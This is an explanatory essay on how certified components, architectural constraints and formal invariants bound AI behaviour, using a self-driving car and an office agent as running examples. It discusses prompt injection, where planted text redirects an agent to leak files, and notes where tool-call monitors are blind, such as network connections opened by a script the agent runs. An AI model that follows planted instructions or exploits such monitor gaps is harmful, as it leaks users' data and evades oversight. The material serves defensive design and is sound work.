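# How certified components, architectural constraints and formal invariants keep an AI system within stated bounds

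## What a design-time guarantee is

A design-time guarantee is a statement, established before a system goes into use, that the system has a certain property whenever a stated list of assumptions holds. For conventional software, the evidence can be a proof about the program text. Such evidence is harder to get for AI systems because their most capable parts are trained rather than programmed, and nobody can tell how those parts will behave just by reading the numbers that training produces. A designer can still rule out some kinds of system behaviour, whatever the learned parts do. The designer can use components that carry a certificate, such as a proof or a computed bound, build the system so that an untrusted component cannot cause certain outcomes, or state mathematically a condition that must always hold and then prove or enforce it.

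One example is an automated car that must not hit the car ahead and relies on a neural network to judge the distance from camera images. Another is an office agent, a language model that reads a company's mail and documents and acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to run a function such as sending an email. It must not send a confidential file outside the company. The learned part of either system can fail. The network may miss a grey car in fog, and the agent may open a document in which an attacker has planted an instruction to forward the file, an attack known as *prompt injection*.

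### Guarantees and tests

Write A for the assumptions and P for the property. A guarantee then has the form

for every possible run r of the system: if A(r), then P(r).

A series of tests establishes only P(r₁), P(r₂), …, P(rₙ) for the n runs that somebody tried. A 2014 University of Washington lecture on software testing quotes Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 remark that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

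That is too strong if taken literally. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, tests do settle the inputs tried, and if the inputs are finite, one can try them all. A computer can quickly test a calendar function on every date within 10,000 years of today, about 7.3 million in all. But there are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible grey images of only 32 by 32 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, and a real camera produces far larger images. The office agent's inputs include any text that anyone might send.

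Attackers make matters worse, since they look for exactly the case that the testers left out. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported on the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computers in order to test their security. Every known team had succeeded. Had one failed, he wrote, the only conclusion would have been that the security state of the system was unknown, because the result depended so much on who was on the team. (A long clean record in ordinary use does support an estimate of how rare failures are, within limits that statistics sets.)

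Agents weaken the link between test results and behaviour in use even further. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken. One is that the system stays the same after it is tested. An agent that keeps a memory changes from one week to the next even if nobody modifies it, so last month's results no longer quite describe it. Richard and colleagues conclude that the record does not support broad claims about how such systems behave. They think narrower claims are achievable if the methods mature, for instance that the system stays inside a bounded range of missions or obeys constraints that software can enforce as it runs.

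Tests are still necessary. The same University of Washington lecture quotes Donald Knuth's 1977 warning about his own code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." A proof applies to a mathematical description, which may describe the actual machine poorly. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris. The arm's engineers wrote 20 requirements in formal notation and checked them both by proof and by monitors during operation. On the physical testbed, some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation did not match what the hardware could do, a problem with A in the formula above.

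Much of A usually describes the *operational domain*, the conditions of use for which the designer claims the guarantee. For the car, these might be driving on dry motorways in daylight, below a certain speed. For the agent, they might be a fixed set of tools and mail accounts, with every file registered and classified. The guarantee places no limits on what the system does outside the domain, so nothing the system does there can make the guarantee false.

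### Why the property must belong to the whole system

Nobody can currently prove that a large neural network will never misjudge a distance, or that a large language model will never obey a planted instruction. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, are hard to verify. They are too big for existing proof methods, their output varies from run to run, and their tasks are so open-ended that it is often hard even to write down what correct behaviour would be. Smaller networks are easier to verify, and the paper cites work on an emergency braking system in which researchers verified a learned controller together with a model of the vehicle.

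Even a proof about the large model would not settle what the car does. Information passes from the sensors to the perception network, then into a description of the scene, then to a planner and finally to the brakes, and some of it can be lost at each handover. If the perception network leaves a pedestrian out of the scene description, the planner may work correctly but plan for an empty street. Zheng and colleagues therefore argue for moving from model-centred evaluation to system-level assurance. They would not make the foundation model the trusted core of the system. It could propose actions, but it would have authority to carry them out only while independently checked components find that the safety conditions are satisfied.

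Their paper is a research agenda by fourteen authors that grew out of a seminar, so it offers an argument but no experiment. Good evidence about each component does not by itself show that the whole system is safe. Combining that evidence is the hardest step, and Zheng and colleagues list the method for doing it among the open problems.

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes a similar argument about misuse, using the example of phishing emails, which lure the recipient to a harmful web page. The email itself is ordinary, and the model that writes it never sees the page, so the only model that reliably refuses to write phishing emails is one that refuses to write any emails. The office agent has much the same problem. Sending a message with a spreadsheet attached is routine if the recipient is a colleague but a leak if the recipient is a competitor, and the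 text of the request may not reveal which it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor restrict the claim mainly to misuse and think it holds less strongly for accidents and prompt injection. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some safety measures do belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. He is surely right, and a designer of the office agent has good reason to pick a model trained to resist planted instructions, because the agent will fail less often. But a guarantee has to rule out failure in every case its assumptions cover, so it has to rest on something other than that training.

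### Properties, components and constraints

That support begins with a *specification*, the mathematical statement of what a system or component must do or must never do. For the car, the specification is that d(t) > 0 for all t, where d(t) is the distance to the car ahead at time t. For the agent, it is that no message to an outside address ever contains data from a confidential file. Both are *safety properties*, which means that any violation would occur at a definite moment, such as when the car hits the one ahead or the email is sent. "The car reaches its destination eventually" is not a safety property, because an observer could not declare it violated at any moment. An *invariant* is a condition on the system's state that must be true at every moment of every run, such as d > 0.

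A *component* is a part of the system with a defined interface, whether trained or programmed. Its *certificate* is checkable evidence that it has a stated property under stated conditions: a proof, a computed bound, or the approval of a certifying body. If the evidence is a proof, users need to trust only the specification and the proof checker, not the source of the component. Zheng and colleagues explain that even a language model may write both a piece of software and its proof, provided that a small independent program checks the proof.

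Components fit together through *contracts*. A contract pairs what a component assumes about its surroundings with what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. The car's perception component might guarantee that its estimate is never more than two metres off, assuming daylight and clean lenses. The planner assumes an error of at most two metres and guarantees a safe gap. If the first guarantee covers the second assumption, the two contracts can be combined into one. A written contract may still be false, and Zheng and colleagues regard contracts for learned components primarily as records of what engineers expect, which still need supporting evidence.

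An *architectural constraint* is a limit on behaviour that comes from how the system is put together, such as a missing connection, a mandatory check or a fallback. In the car, the learned driving program might have no direct connection to the throttle and brakes. Its commands pass through a monitor, which switches control to a simple, verified braking program when the gap becomes too small. Engineers call this arrangement *runtime assurance*. The certified components are the braking program and, if it can be certified, the distance estimate. The constraint is the forced route through the monitor, and the invariant is the condition on the gap that the monitor enforces.

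The simplest constraint for the office agent is to give it no tool that sends mail, which is effective but too restrictive to be of much use. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a more flexible one, a capability monitor. The monitor keeps a set C of tools the agent may use and a fixed set R of tools to withdraw. When the agent reads untrusted data, the monitor removes the tools in R from C. If "send email" is in R, an agent that has just opened a stranger's document cannot send any mail, however persuasive the document is. This also blocks legitimate mail, unless a trusted input restores the tool.

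*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) combines all three means in a task close to that of the office agent. The agent may send Alice only the public fields of a private report, and only once. Each piece of data carries an *information-flow label*, such as "Confidential", that passes to whatever the agent derives from it. The invariant is that only data labeled "Public" reaches the mail tool. The constraint is that every call goes through a monitor first. The core of the monitor is a certified component, written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about the program. If the agent tries to send Alice the raw report, or the permitted summary a second time, the monitor stops the call before it reaches the mail tool.

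### The reference monitor and the trusted base

In 1972 the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, though some of them might be hostile and able to run any program they liked. The panel for which Anderson wrote the report proposed to build such computers around a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough that one can be sure its analysis and testing are complete.

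Under the second requirement, Anderson wrote, any programs exempt from the check belong to the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small. His example was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on a user's behalf. This made the operating system part of the monitor, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse completely.

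The same difficulty arises with agents, because many monitors sit where the agent issues its tool calls and, as *Kairos* (2026) points out, can observe only the actions that the agent declares. An agent that may run scripts can declare "run this script" without declaring the network connection that the script opens. *Kairos* therefore puts the monitor at the boundary through which all input and output must pass and isolates the agent from every other channel. For agents that work through a command line, *Tether* (2026) traces the requests that a command makes to the operating system and infers from them what the command did, such as copying or uploading a file. A formally verified policy engine then checks the inferred actions. This catches more, but the guarantee depends on the inference as well as on the proof.

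A guarantee's *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, and it is nearly always larger than the part that has been proved correct. Anderson already listed what his concept left out: the identification of users, locks on the doors, protected communication lines, and working hardware. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues do the same for their monitor. Their proofs cover the Lean core, but not the Python code that translates the policy and carries each call to the core, the Lean compiler, or the function that strips a report down to its public fields. If that function lets a secret through, the secret will be labeled "Public" and the monitor will let the message go. The monitor also can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote. Without a rule on where the body of the message must come from, the agent can send Alice any other text labeled "Public".

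A phrase like "formally verified agent" conveys very little unless it is clear which property was verified, on which assumptions, and with which trusted base. For the report task, the property is that the agent sends only public data, only to Alice, and at most once. The assumptions include that the agent makes one call at a time and that every message leaves by a route the monitor covers. The trusted base includes the Python code, the stripping function, the labels on the source files and the company directory that supplies Alice's address. For the car, the property might be that the gap never closes, assuming that the distance estimate is accurate to within two metres and that the brakes deliver a certain deceleration. The trusted base would be the monitor, the braking program, the computer they run on and the wiring to the brakes.

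## Choosing what to bound and writing it as an invariant

Before anyone can prove that a car keeps its distance or that an agent keeps a secret, someone has to decide that these properties are worth proving and write them as conditions that a program can check. Safety engineers begin with a hazard analysis.

### From harms to constraints

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is the hazard analysis that researchers have most recently applied to AI. It starts from *losses*, the outcomes that stakeholders want to avoid, such as an injury. The analyst then looks for *hazards*, the states of the system that can lead to a loss. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unsafe at any AUC* that engineers work on hazards because they can still act before a loss occurs, either by redesigning the system so that it never enters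 the hazardous state or by adding a control that brings it back to a safe one.

A constraint restates a hazard as a state that the system must not enter. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds a second layer of if-then constraints, which specify how the system must respond if it enters that state anyway. The analyst next draws the system as a hierarchy of controllers and the processes they control, and examines each command. A command can create a hazard if the controller omits it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, or ends it at the wrong time. Finally, the analyst works out why a controller might do any of these things.

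For the car, the loss is that somebody gets hurt. The hazard is that the car is too close to stop in time if the one ahead brakes hard, so the constraint is that it must always keep enough distance to stop. The driving program violates this if it fails to brake when the gap is short, accelerates into the gap, brakes late, or releases the brakes early. It might do so because the network failed to detect the grey car in the fog, because an image arrived late, or because the road is wet. Braking hard when the motorway ahead is clear is also unsafe because it endangers the car behind, so a monitor that brakes whenever its inputs are uncertain is not necessarily safe.

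*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) starts by listing the people an agent affects and what each of them values, then defines a loss for each value. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and emails the participants. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, and its email to the colleagues reveals the appointment. No attacker is involved, and each tool does what it was built to do. The user values privacy, so the first requirement is that emails leave out private information unless the user authorises it. The colleagues value timely notice, so the agent must also promptly notify the other participants of any change.

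The same steps work for the office agent. The loss is that a competitor learns what is in a confidential file, and the hazard is a message to an outside recipient that contains data from such a file. The unsafe commands include attaching the file, pasting a paragraph of it into an email, sharing a link to it, inviting an outsider to a calendar event that has it attached, and removing its "confidential" label. A designer who started from "check the attachments" would miss most of these.

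The method gives the analyst no way to know when the list is complete. Kroll and colleagues warn that a real system can easily have more possible behaviours than the organisation assumes. Automating the analysis creates the opposite problem of too many requirements. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, used a language model to carry out STPA for a medical-records assistant and got 5,138 candidate requirements. They drew a random 4 percent, merged and sampled again, and ended up with 38, without any expert judging which ones mattered. For controllers trained by trial and error, *RL-STPA* (2026) keeps the first step of the method but looks for the causes of losses by experiment, because a diagram of the control structure does not show what a trained controller will do.

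### What a monitor can enforce

Some constraints can be enforced during operation and others cannot, and mathematics partly determines which. A run of the system can be written as a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, and a property as the set of runs that have it. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the standard definitions in *Defining Liveness* (1985). A property is a *safety* property if every run that lacks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. "The agent never leaks a file" is a safety property because nothing the agent does later can undo a leak. A property is a *liveness* property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. "The agent eventually answers" is a liveness property because the answer may still come, however long the customer has waited. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and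 a liveness property. For example, "the agent answers every customer and never leaks a file" combines the liveness property that every customer gets an answer with the safety property that no file is leaked.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider showed that if a monitor can only watch a program and halt it, it can enforce only safety properties. When the monitor halts a program, it has seen just a finite beginning of the run and rejects every run that begins that way, so it may halt only when no continuation would be acceptable. It must also halt every bad run at some finite point. Every bad run must therefore have a finite beginning that no continuation could make acceptable, which is the definition of a safety property. Such a monitor cannot make the agent answer, because an answer could still come after any finite wait, and halting the agent would prevent it.

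A deadline turns many liveness properties into safety properties. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, write deadlines in a notation called signal temporal logic:

G(C → F[0,Δt] R)

This means that whenever C holds, R must hold at some point within the next Δt. For example, the brakes must come on within 100 milliseconds after a hazard is detected. A violation now occurs at a definite time, when the deadline passes without R having held. A monitor that can only halt a program still can't enforce the deadline, because time keeps passing after the program halts.

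A safety property is enforceable only if the monitor can also observe the relevant event, decide in time, and prevent it. For example, "the car never touches the one ahead" is a safety property, but halting the program one metre from the other car's bumper does not prevent a collision, because the car keeps moving. The designer has to find an earlier condition that is violated while there is still time to brake.

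Confidentiality is subtler. Whether an email contains information from a file depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different, so it is not strictly a fact about a single run. For example, an agent that has read the merger plans and answers "yes" when asked whether there will be a merger gives the secret away without copying any text. Michael Clarkson and Schneider later named conditions that compare several runs *hyperproperties*. Designers usually replace them with a safety property about labels, under which everything the agent produces after reading a confidential file is labeled confidential, and nothing labeled confidential may be sent out. This rule is stricter than necessary, because it also blocks an unrelated lunch invitation that the agent writes after reading the file.

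Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied monitors that can suppress actions and insert new ones as well as halt the system. In *Edit Automata* (2005) and later work, they required that the monitor's output always satisfy the property and that an acceptable run pass through essentially unchanged. Such a monitor can enforce some properties that are not safety properties, by holding actions back until the run is acceptable again and then releasing them. Under a rule of this sort from Doshi and colleagues, a change to an event must be directly followed by an email to every participant. A monitor that halts the agent after the change leaves the participants uninformed, but one that edits can hold back the change until the emails are ready, or send them itself. This works only for actions that can wait, so the monitor can't hold back a search if the agent needs the result to choose its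 next step.

Hong and colleagues examined the policies of three agents, one for customer service, one for in-car voice assistance and one for medical records, and judged that conventional program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements. Simple checks were enough for 88 of these, such as comparing the name on a ticket with the customer's name before cancelling it. The other five needed rules about the order of calls or the flow of information. The enforceable share was lowest for medical records, at 34 of 57, and a language model had written that policy for the study, so the figures are better evidence about narrow commercial agents than about the hardest settings.

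### Rules that resist formal treatment

Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 benchmarks that test whether agents are safe or secure. In 61 percent, the designers gave the agent no rules, and in another 24 percent they gave only goals, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without defining "unsafe". In one benchmark for sales agents, telling the user whether a lead is qualified "considering recent discussions" counts as a privacy violation, but the agent is supposed to answer when the question begins "after assessing recent discussions", and no rule could produce both verdicts.

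"Do not deceive" is a harder case, and better drafting would not be enough to save it. There is no agreed formal definition. Most accounts of deception refer to what the speaker believes and intends, and people disagree on whether a true but misleading statement counts. Even with a definition, a monitor placed between the agent and its tools sees only text. It has no access to the agent's beliefs, if the agent has any, and usually no independent record of the truth. "Do no harm" fails in a similar way. The harm may come weeks later, to somebody who appears in none of the company's records, and whether it is harm at all depends on what would have happened otherwise. (Some researchers hope to define harm over a mathematical model of the whole world, which is a far larger undertaking.)

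A monitor may be unable to check a constraint that is clear to people. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes a constraint that if a model's capabilities or autonomy exceed what its safeguards were calibrated for, the system must detect the mismatch and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model. The constraint is sensible and has an if-then form, but a monitor can't check it because no sensor measures "capabilities". For now, it is an instruction to the people who evaluate the model.

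The requirements that Hong and colleagues could not enforce fell into four groups: tone, made-up information, following a set procedure, and anything that calls for common sense. The procedures are a surprising inclusion because a rule that the agent must ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip is about order, which makes it a textbook safety property. But the questions are free text, so the monitor can't reliably detect which one the agent has asked. Hong and colleagues suggest changing the system to make the event visible to the monitor, for instance by giving the two stages to two separate agents.

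The other remedy is a cruder rule. For "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it", the system could block the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". This rule is enforceable, but it will infuriate customers who write "I want my money back". A fixed template is a better trade-off. After the agent cancels a ticket, a conventional program displays the summary of the cancellation, so the agent's own wording cannot misstate it there. This enforces a small part of "do not deceive".

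Any such replacement can go wrong unnoticed. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American health-care providers used to find the patients who most needed extra care. Its developers could not measure need, so they used past costs. Because Black patients spend far less on health care for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated how ill they were, even though its developers had explicitly worried about bias. A proof that the model ranked patients correctly by cost would not have corrected this bias.

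### Inductive invariants

Suppose the constraint is enforceable. The designer must still show that it holds at every moment of every run, and there are infinitely many runs. Induction reduces the task to a pair of checks. A condition I is an *inductive invariant* if

I(s) is true of every starting state s, and

if I(s) is true and the system can step from s to s′, then I(s′) is true.

If I also implies the property P that the designer cares about, then P holds forever.

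Many conditions that are always true are not inductive. For example, "no confidential data has left the company" is true in a state where the agent's notes contain an unlabeled copy of a confidential paragraph but nothing has been sent. If the agent then mails the notes to a customer, the monitor finds no label and lets the email through, making the condition false. The system may never be able to reach that state, but the proof must cover it unless the invariant rules it out. The designer therefore strengthens the condition to say that nothing confidential has left and that everything derived from a confidential file carries the label.

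The second check goes through the tools one at a time. The tool that reads a file must copy the file's label. The tool that summarises several files must give the summary the strictest of their labels. The mail tool must block labelled data if any recipient is outside. A tool that removes labels breaks the invariant unless the designer limits it to authorised people, and then the guarantee covers only files that nobody has released. Every new tool needs its own check. If someone installs a translation tool that sends text to an outside web service, the old proof no longer applies.

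### The safe following distance

For the car, d is the distance to the vehicle ahead. The condition d > 0 is not inductive either, because a car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) one metre behind a braking lorry satisfies it but can hit the lorry a moment later. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, gave a stronger condition in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), as part of a set of rules they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

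The rule for following another car comes from a worst case. Our car drives at speed v and the one ahead at speed u. The car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. Our car takes a response time ρ to react, during which it may even be accelerating, at up to a. It then brakes with at least b_min. In the response time it covers vρ + aρ²/2 and reaches the speed v + ρa, from which it needs another (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) to stop. Meanwhile the car ahead travels u²/(2b_max). The gap has to make up the difference:

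d_safe = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) − u²/(2b_max)

or zero if this is negative. With both cars at 25 m/s, a response time of 0.5 s, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s², the terms are 12.5 + 0.4 + 87.8 − 39.1, so the car needs about 61.6 m.

Even d ≥ d_safe is not quite inductive. If the car ahead brakes when the gap is exactly 61.6 m, the gap falls below the formula's value during the half second in which our car has not yet reacted. The formula allowed for that half second, so no harm is done, but the invariant has to keep track of how much of it is left. Let τ be the remaining response time. It equals ρ while the gap is larger than d_safe, runs down to zero once the gap has shrunk to d_safe, and stays at zero while the car brakes. The condition

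d ≥ vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + τa)²/(2b_min) − u²/(2b_max)

is inductive. As the cars close in on each other, the right-hand side falls at least as fast as the gap does, provided that neither car exceeds its assumed limits. In the very worst case the two cars come to rest with their bumpers touching, so a designer will want to add a margin.

The proof's guarantee depends on those assumed limits. Suppose the road is wet and our car can brake at only 3 m/s², while the car ahead has better tyres and can still brake at 8 m/s². The distance needed is now about 90.9 m. At a gap of 65 m, the invariant is still satisfied according to the monitor, which calculates with 4 m/s², but the cars will collide if the one ahead brakes hard. If both cars could brake at only 3 m/s², about 26 m would be enough, so the danger comes from the difference between them. The designer can calculate with the worst road in the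 operational domain and leave a very long gap in all weather, exclude wet roads from the domain, or measure the road's grip, which makes the sensor part of the trusted base.

Measurement errors also need allowances. If the distance estimate may be two metres off, the car has to react at 63.6 m. If the car ahead is driving at 24 m/s and the sensors report 25, the formula gives a distance about 3 m too short. A monitor that checks 20 times a second can notice a problem 0.05 s late, and ρ has to include this delay.

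Finally, the condition must be true at the start. A driver who cuts in 20 m ahead makes it false at once, and no controller can prevent that. The name includes "responsibility" because the rules treat the driver who cut in as at fault. They also require our car to restore the distance. The rules therefore establish that our car does not cause a collision of this kind, which is a weaker claim than "the car never hits the one ahead".

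### Checking that the formula means what its author meant

A proof checker will accept a valid proof of a formula that doesn't state the intended property. The most common problem is a formula of the form "if A, then B", which is true whenever A is false. A *vacuity check* tests whether the formula held only because A was never true.

Yang and Wang encountered this problem in tests of FAME, their framework for turning formulas into small monitoring programs. They derive the formulas from a hazard analysis, then try to violate them in simulation with sensor faults, rain, fog, glare and half-hidden pedestrians, all within the operational domain. Engineers classify each violation as either a false alarm, which calls for a change in the formula, or a real danger that the AI component missed. This process tests the specification as well as the network, but engineers can make thresholds too lenient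 when they adjust them to prevent false alarms.

The test case was a network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. The specification required that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6 percent. The network failed in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In the other two, the network had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The specification covered only objects classified as pedestrians, so these errors did not violate it.

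Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule, that the network must never label a pedestrian as a statue. This is easy to check in the simulator, which has a record of which objects are pedestrians. A car on the road has no such record, so the rule can help engineers test and retrain the network but cannot run as a monitor unless a second sensor independently identifies pedestrians. Their example of a precise requirement also has a loophole. Whenever a pedestrian is within 30 m, the confidence must exceed 0.8 at some point in the next 0.1 s. At 30 frames a second, the network could miss the pedestrian in two out of three frames and still comply.

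An exhaustive search can replace hand-picked scenarios if the model is small enough. Doshi and colleagues described their calendar agent in Alloy, a modeling language whose analyser examines every run up to a chosen length. Without rules, the analyser quickly found runs in which private data ended up in an outside email. With the rules in force it found none, and harmless runs remained possible, such as creating an event, moving it and telling the participants. Checking for harmless runs is essential because a policy that forbids everything would also prevent leaks. The search would still miss a leak that takes more steps than the chosen length.

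### Translating written policies with language models

Most companies already have rules for their staff, written in prose. Several systems from 2026 use a language model to translate such rules into formal ones, which a conventional program then enforces on every tool call. The model does most of its work in advance, when others can check its output.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) leaves the language model very little freedom in writing rules. Each rule consists of a list of tools and one condition from a fixed vocabulary that a person prepares for each field of business. The rule forbids the tools either while the condition holds or until it holds. The model translates each clause of the policy five times, and a candidate rule is kept only if it appears in a majority of the translations. A program then compares the remaining candidates with the tool descriptions, without using a theorem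 prover or another language model.

These comparisons showed that 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline's policy could not work as written, nor could 7 of 53 for a retailer's. One clause required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The rule made from it blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past that step. Another rule required the customer's approval to look up a flight. After repairs and the removal of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules were left. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on a separate batch of candidates, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake. The checks examine each rule separately, so two rules that each block the tool the other needs will both pass.

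In simulated customer service, the share of record-changing calls that broke company policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the retailer. Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. The airline agent made only a third as many changes as before because the program refused so many attempts, but the agent did not complete fewer tasks.

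A rule can be enforced correctly and still misstate the policy it came from. One phone company's policy required the agent to confirm that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is when the company should send them. Yu and colleagues catch such reversals by replaying the rules over recorded conversations that ended well. The reversed rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

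Less drastic errors got through. The airline forbids changes to basic-economy flights but lets those passengers upgrade their cabin, and the compiled rule refused both. In tests with planted instructions, a rule for calendar events was too weak. The policy required the user to have requested the event's title and participants, but the rule checked only that the user had requested some change, so an attacker's hotel booking went into the calendar. Some clauses were never compiled into rules. For the retailer, two missing clauses, on where refunds go and on exchanging an item for itself, account for 21 of the 40 remaining violations.

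Even a faithful rule may not be a good one. For a workplace chat system, Yu and colleagues wrote a policy whose main rules let the agent act only on people, channels and addresses the user had named. Attack success fell from 70.5 percent to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 90.5 to 14.3 percent, because much legitimate work involved names the agent had to look up.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use a language model to translate policies into Cedar, an existing language for access rules that security engineers can read. Cedar's own tools check for syntax errors, nonexistent names, rules that can never apply and conflicting rules, and the model gets up to three more attempts to fix any problems. A second language model judges whether each rule means the same as the original sentence. Cedar evaluates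 each request separately, so it has no natural way to express rules about the order of actions.

Mondl and colleagues tried this on the medical-records policy of Hong and colleagues, who had programmed 23 of its 88 rules by hand. The Cedar policy would have blocked 167 of 300 recorded runs in which the agent did ordinary tasks with those 23 rules in place. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that the Cedar policy covers more of the medical-records policy, which it probably does. But it would also have blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. This could mean that the Cedar policy is thorough or that it makes the agent's job impossible. They can't determine which from their experiment, because they did not measure how many tasks an agent can complete under the policy.

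Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. They first reduce every situation to a record r with finitely many possible values, such as whether the tool is allowed for this task and whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The policy assigns each record a verdict v, allow or deny. For each security requirement A, the solver then searches for a counterexample:

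is there an r and a v such that r is a possible record, the policy gives r the verdict v, and A is violated?

If there is a counterexample, it reveals a gap or a conflict, and the language model revises the policy. If there is none for any requirement, administrators review the policy and it is then frozen. The result covers all possible records, but not requirements that nobody wrote down. It also doesn't establish that the records are true, and a language model fills in some of them while the agent is running. If that model wrongly reports that an account number came from the user, the policy will give the wrong verdict even though it has been verified.

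With the defence, at most 0.7 percent of held-out attacks from AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing, open-ended tasks, succeeded against each of four models, compared with 3.6 to 11.1 percent without it. Completion of ordinary tasks fell by between zero and about 17 percentage points. However, policies transfer poorly to new settings. One developed on a different benchmark stopped every attack on AgentDyn, but the agent completed only 10 percent of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks, compared with 76.7 percent without a defence.

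The errors that automatic checks miss are mostly errors of meaning, and human reviewers have to catch them. Comparing the rules with a second formal version by another author can miss these errors too, because both versions may contain the same one. Yu and colleagues compared their airline rules with a hand-written set, but both wrongly banned cabin upgrades, so the comparison showed perfect agreement on that point. They found the mistake by having another language model judge individual refusals and then checking the disputed facts in the transcripts. The judge also made mistakes. In a separate audit of 160 calls, it disagreed with the hand-written rules 77 times, and it had its facts wrong in 30 of those cases.

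Another 43 disagreements came from an ambiguity in the policy. The airline requires the customer's confirmation before a change, but the policy doesn't say whether one "yes" covers several changes announced together. On the strict reading, 66.3 percent of the unprotected agent's changes broke the rules, compared with 36.8 percent on the lenient one. A solver can't determine which reading the airline meant, so someone has to ask the airline.

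## Dividing the system into components with contracts

The invariant for the following distance describes the whole car, but one team trains the perception network, another programs the planner, and a supplier delivers the brakes. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, the designer writes a contract for each component, checks that something guarantees whatever each contract assumes, and then derives the property of the whole system from the contracts.

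In *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, a run satisfies a contract with assumption A and guarantee G if the formula

A → G

is true of it. A component therefore satisfies its contract in any run where the assumption is false, whatever it does. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses contracts in which both A and G are invariants. The component may rely on A at every step and must keep G true at every step, so an inductive proof of G only has to consider states in which A holds.

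Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for the claim that every system which contains the component M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The simplest rule for combining two components is

if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

Here M₁ ∥ M₂ stands for the two components running together, and "true" means that nothing is assumed. Two components with a thousand states each can have a million combined states, and the rule removes the need to search through them.

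### Three contracts for the car

Let d be the true gap to the car ahead, e the network's estimate of it, and d_safe the worst-case safe distance, which is about 61.6 m when both cars drive at 25 m/s.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Daylight, visibility of at least 200 m, a clean lens | e is within 1 m of d |
| Planner | e is within 1 m of d; full braking gives at least 4 m/s² within 0.3 s of the order; the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s²; nobody cuts in | The car never hits the one ahead |
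| Brakes | A dry road, sound brake pads | At least 4 m/s² within 0.3 s of an order for full braking |

The planner's contract needs its own proof. Suppose the planner orders full braking whenever the estimated gap e is at most d_safe + 1.5 m. If the true gap is at most d_safe + 0.5 m and the estimate is off by at most a metre, e is within that threshold and the planner orders braking. The planner takes up to 0.2 s to issue the order and the brakes take up to 0.3 s to respond, for a total of at most the 0.5 s response time in the formula for d_safe. If the trip starts with a safe gap, the following-distance invariant then guarantees at least half a metre between the bumpers, even in the worst case. At 25 m/s, the planner orders braking when the estimated gap falls to 63.1 m.

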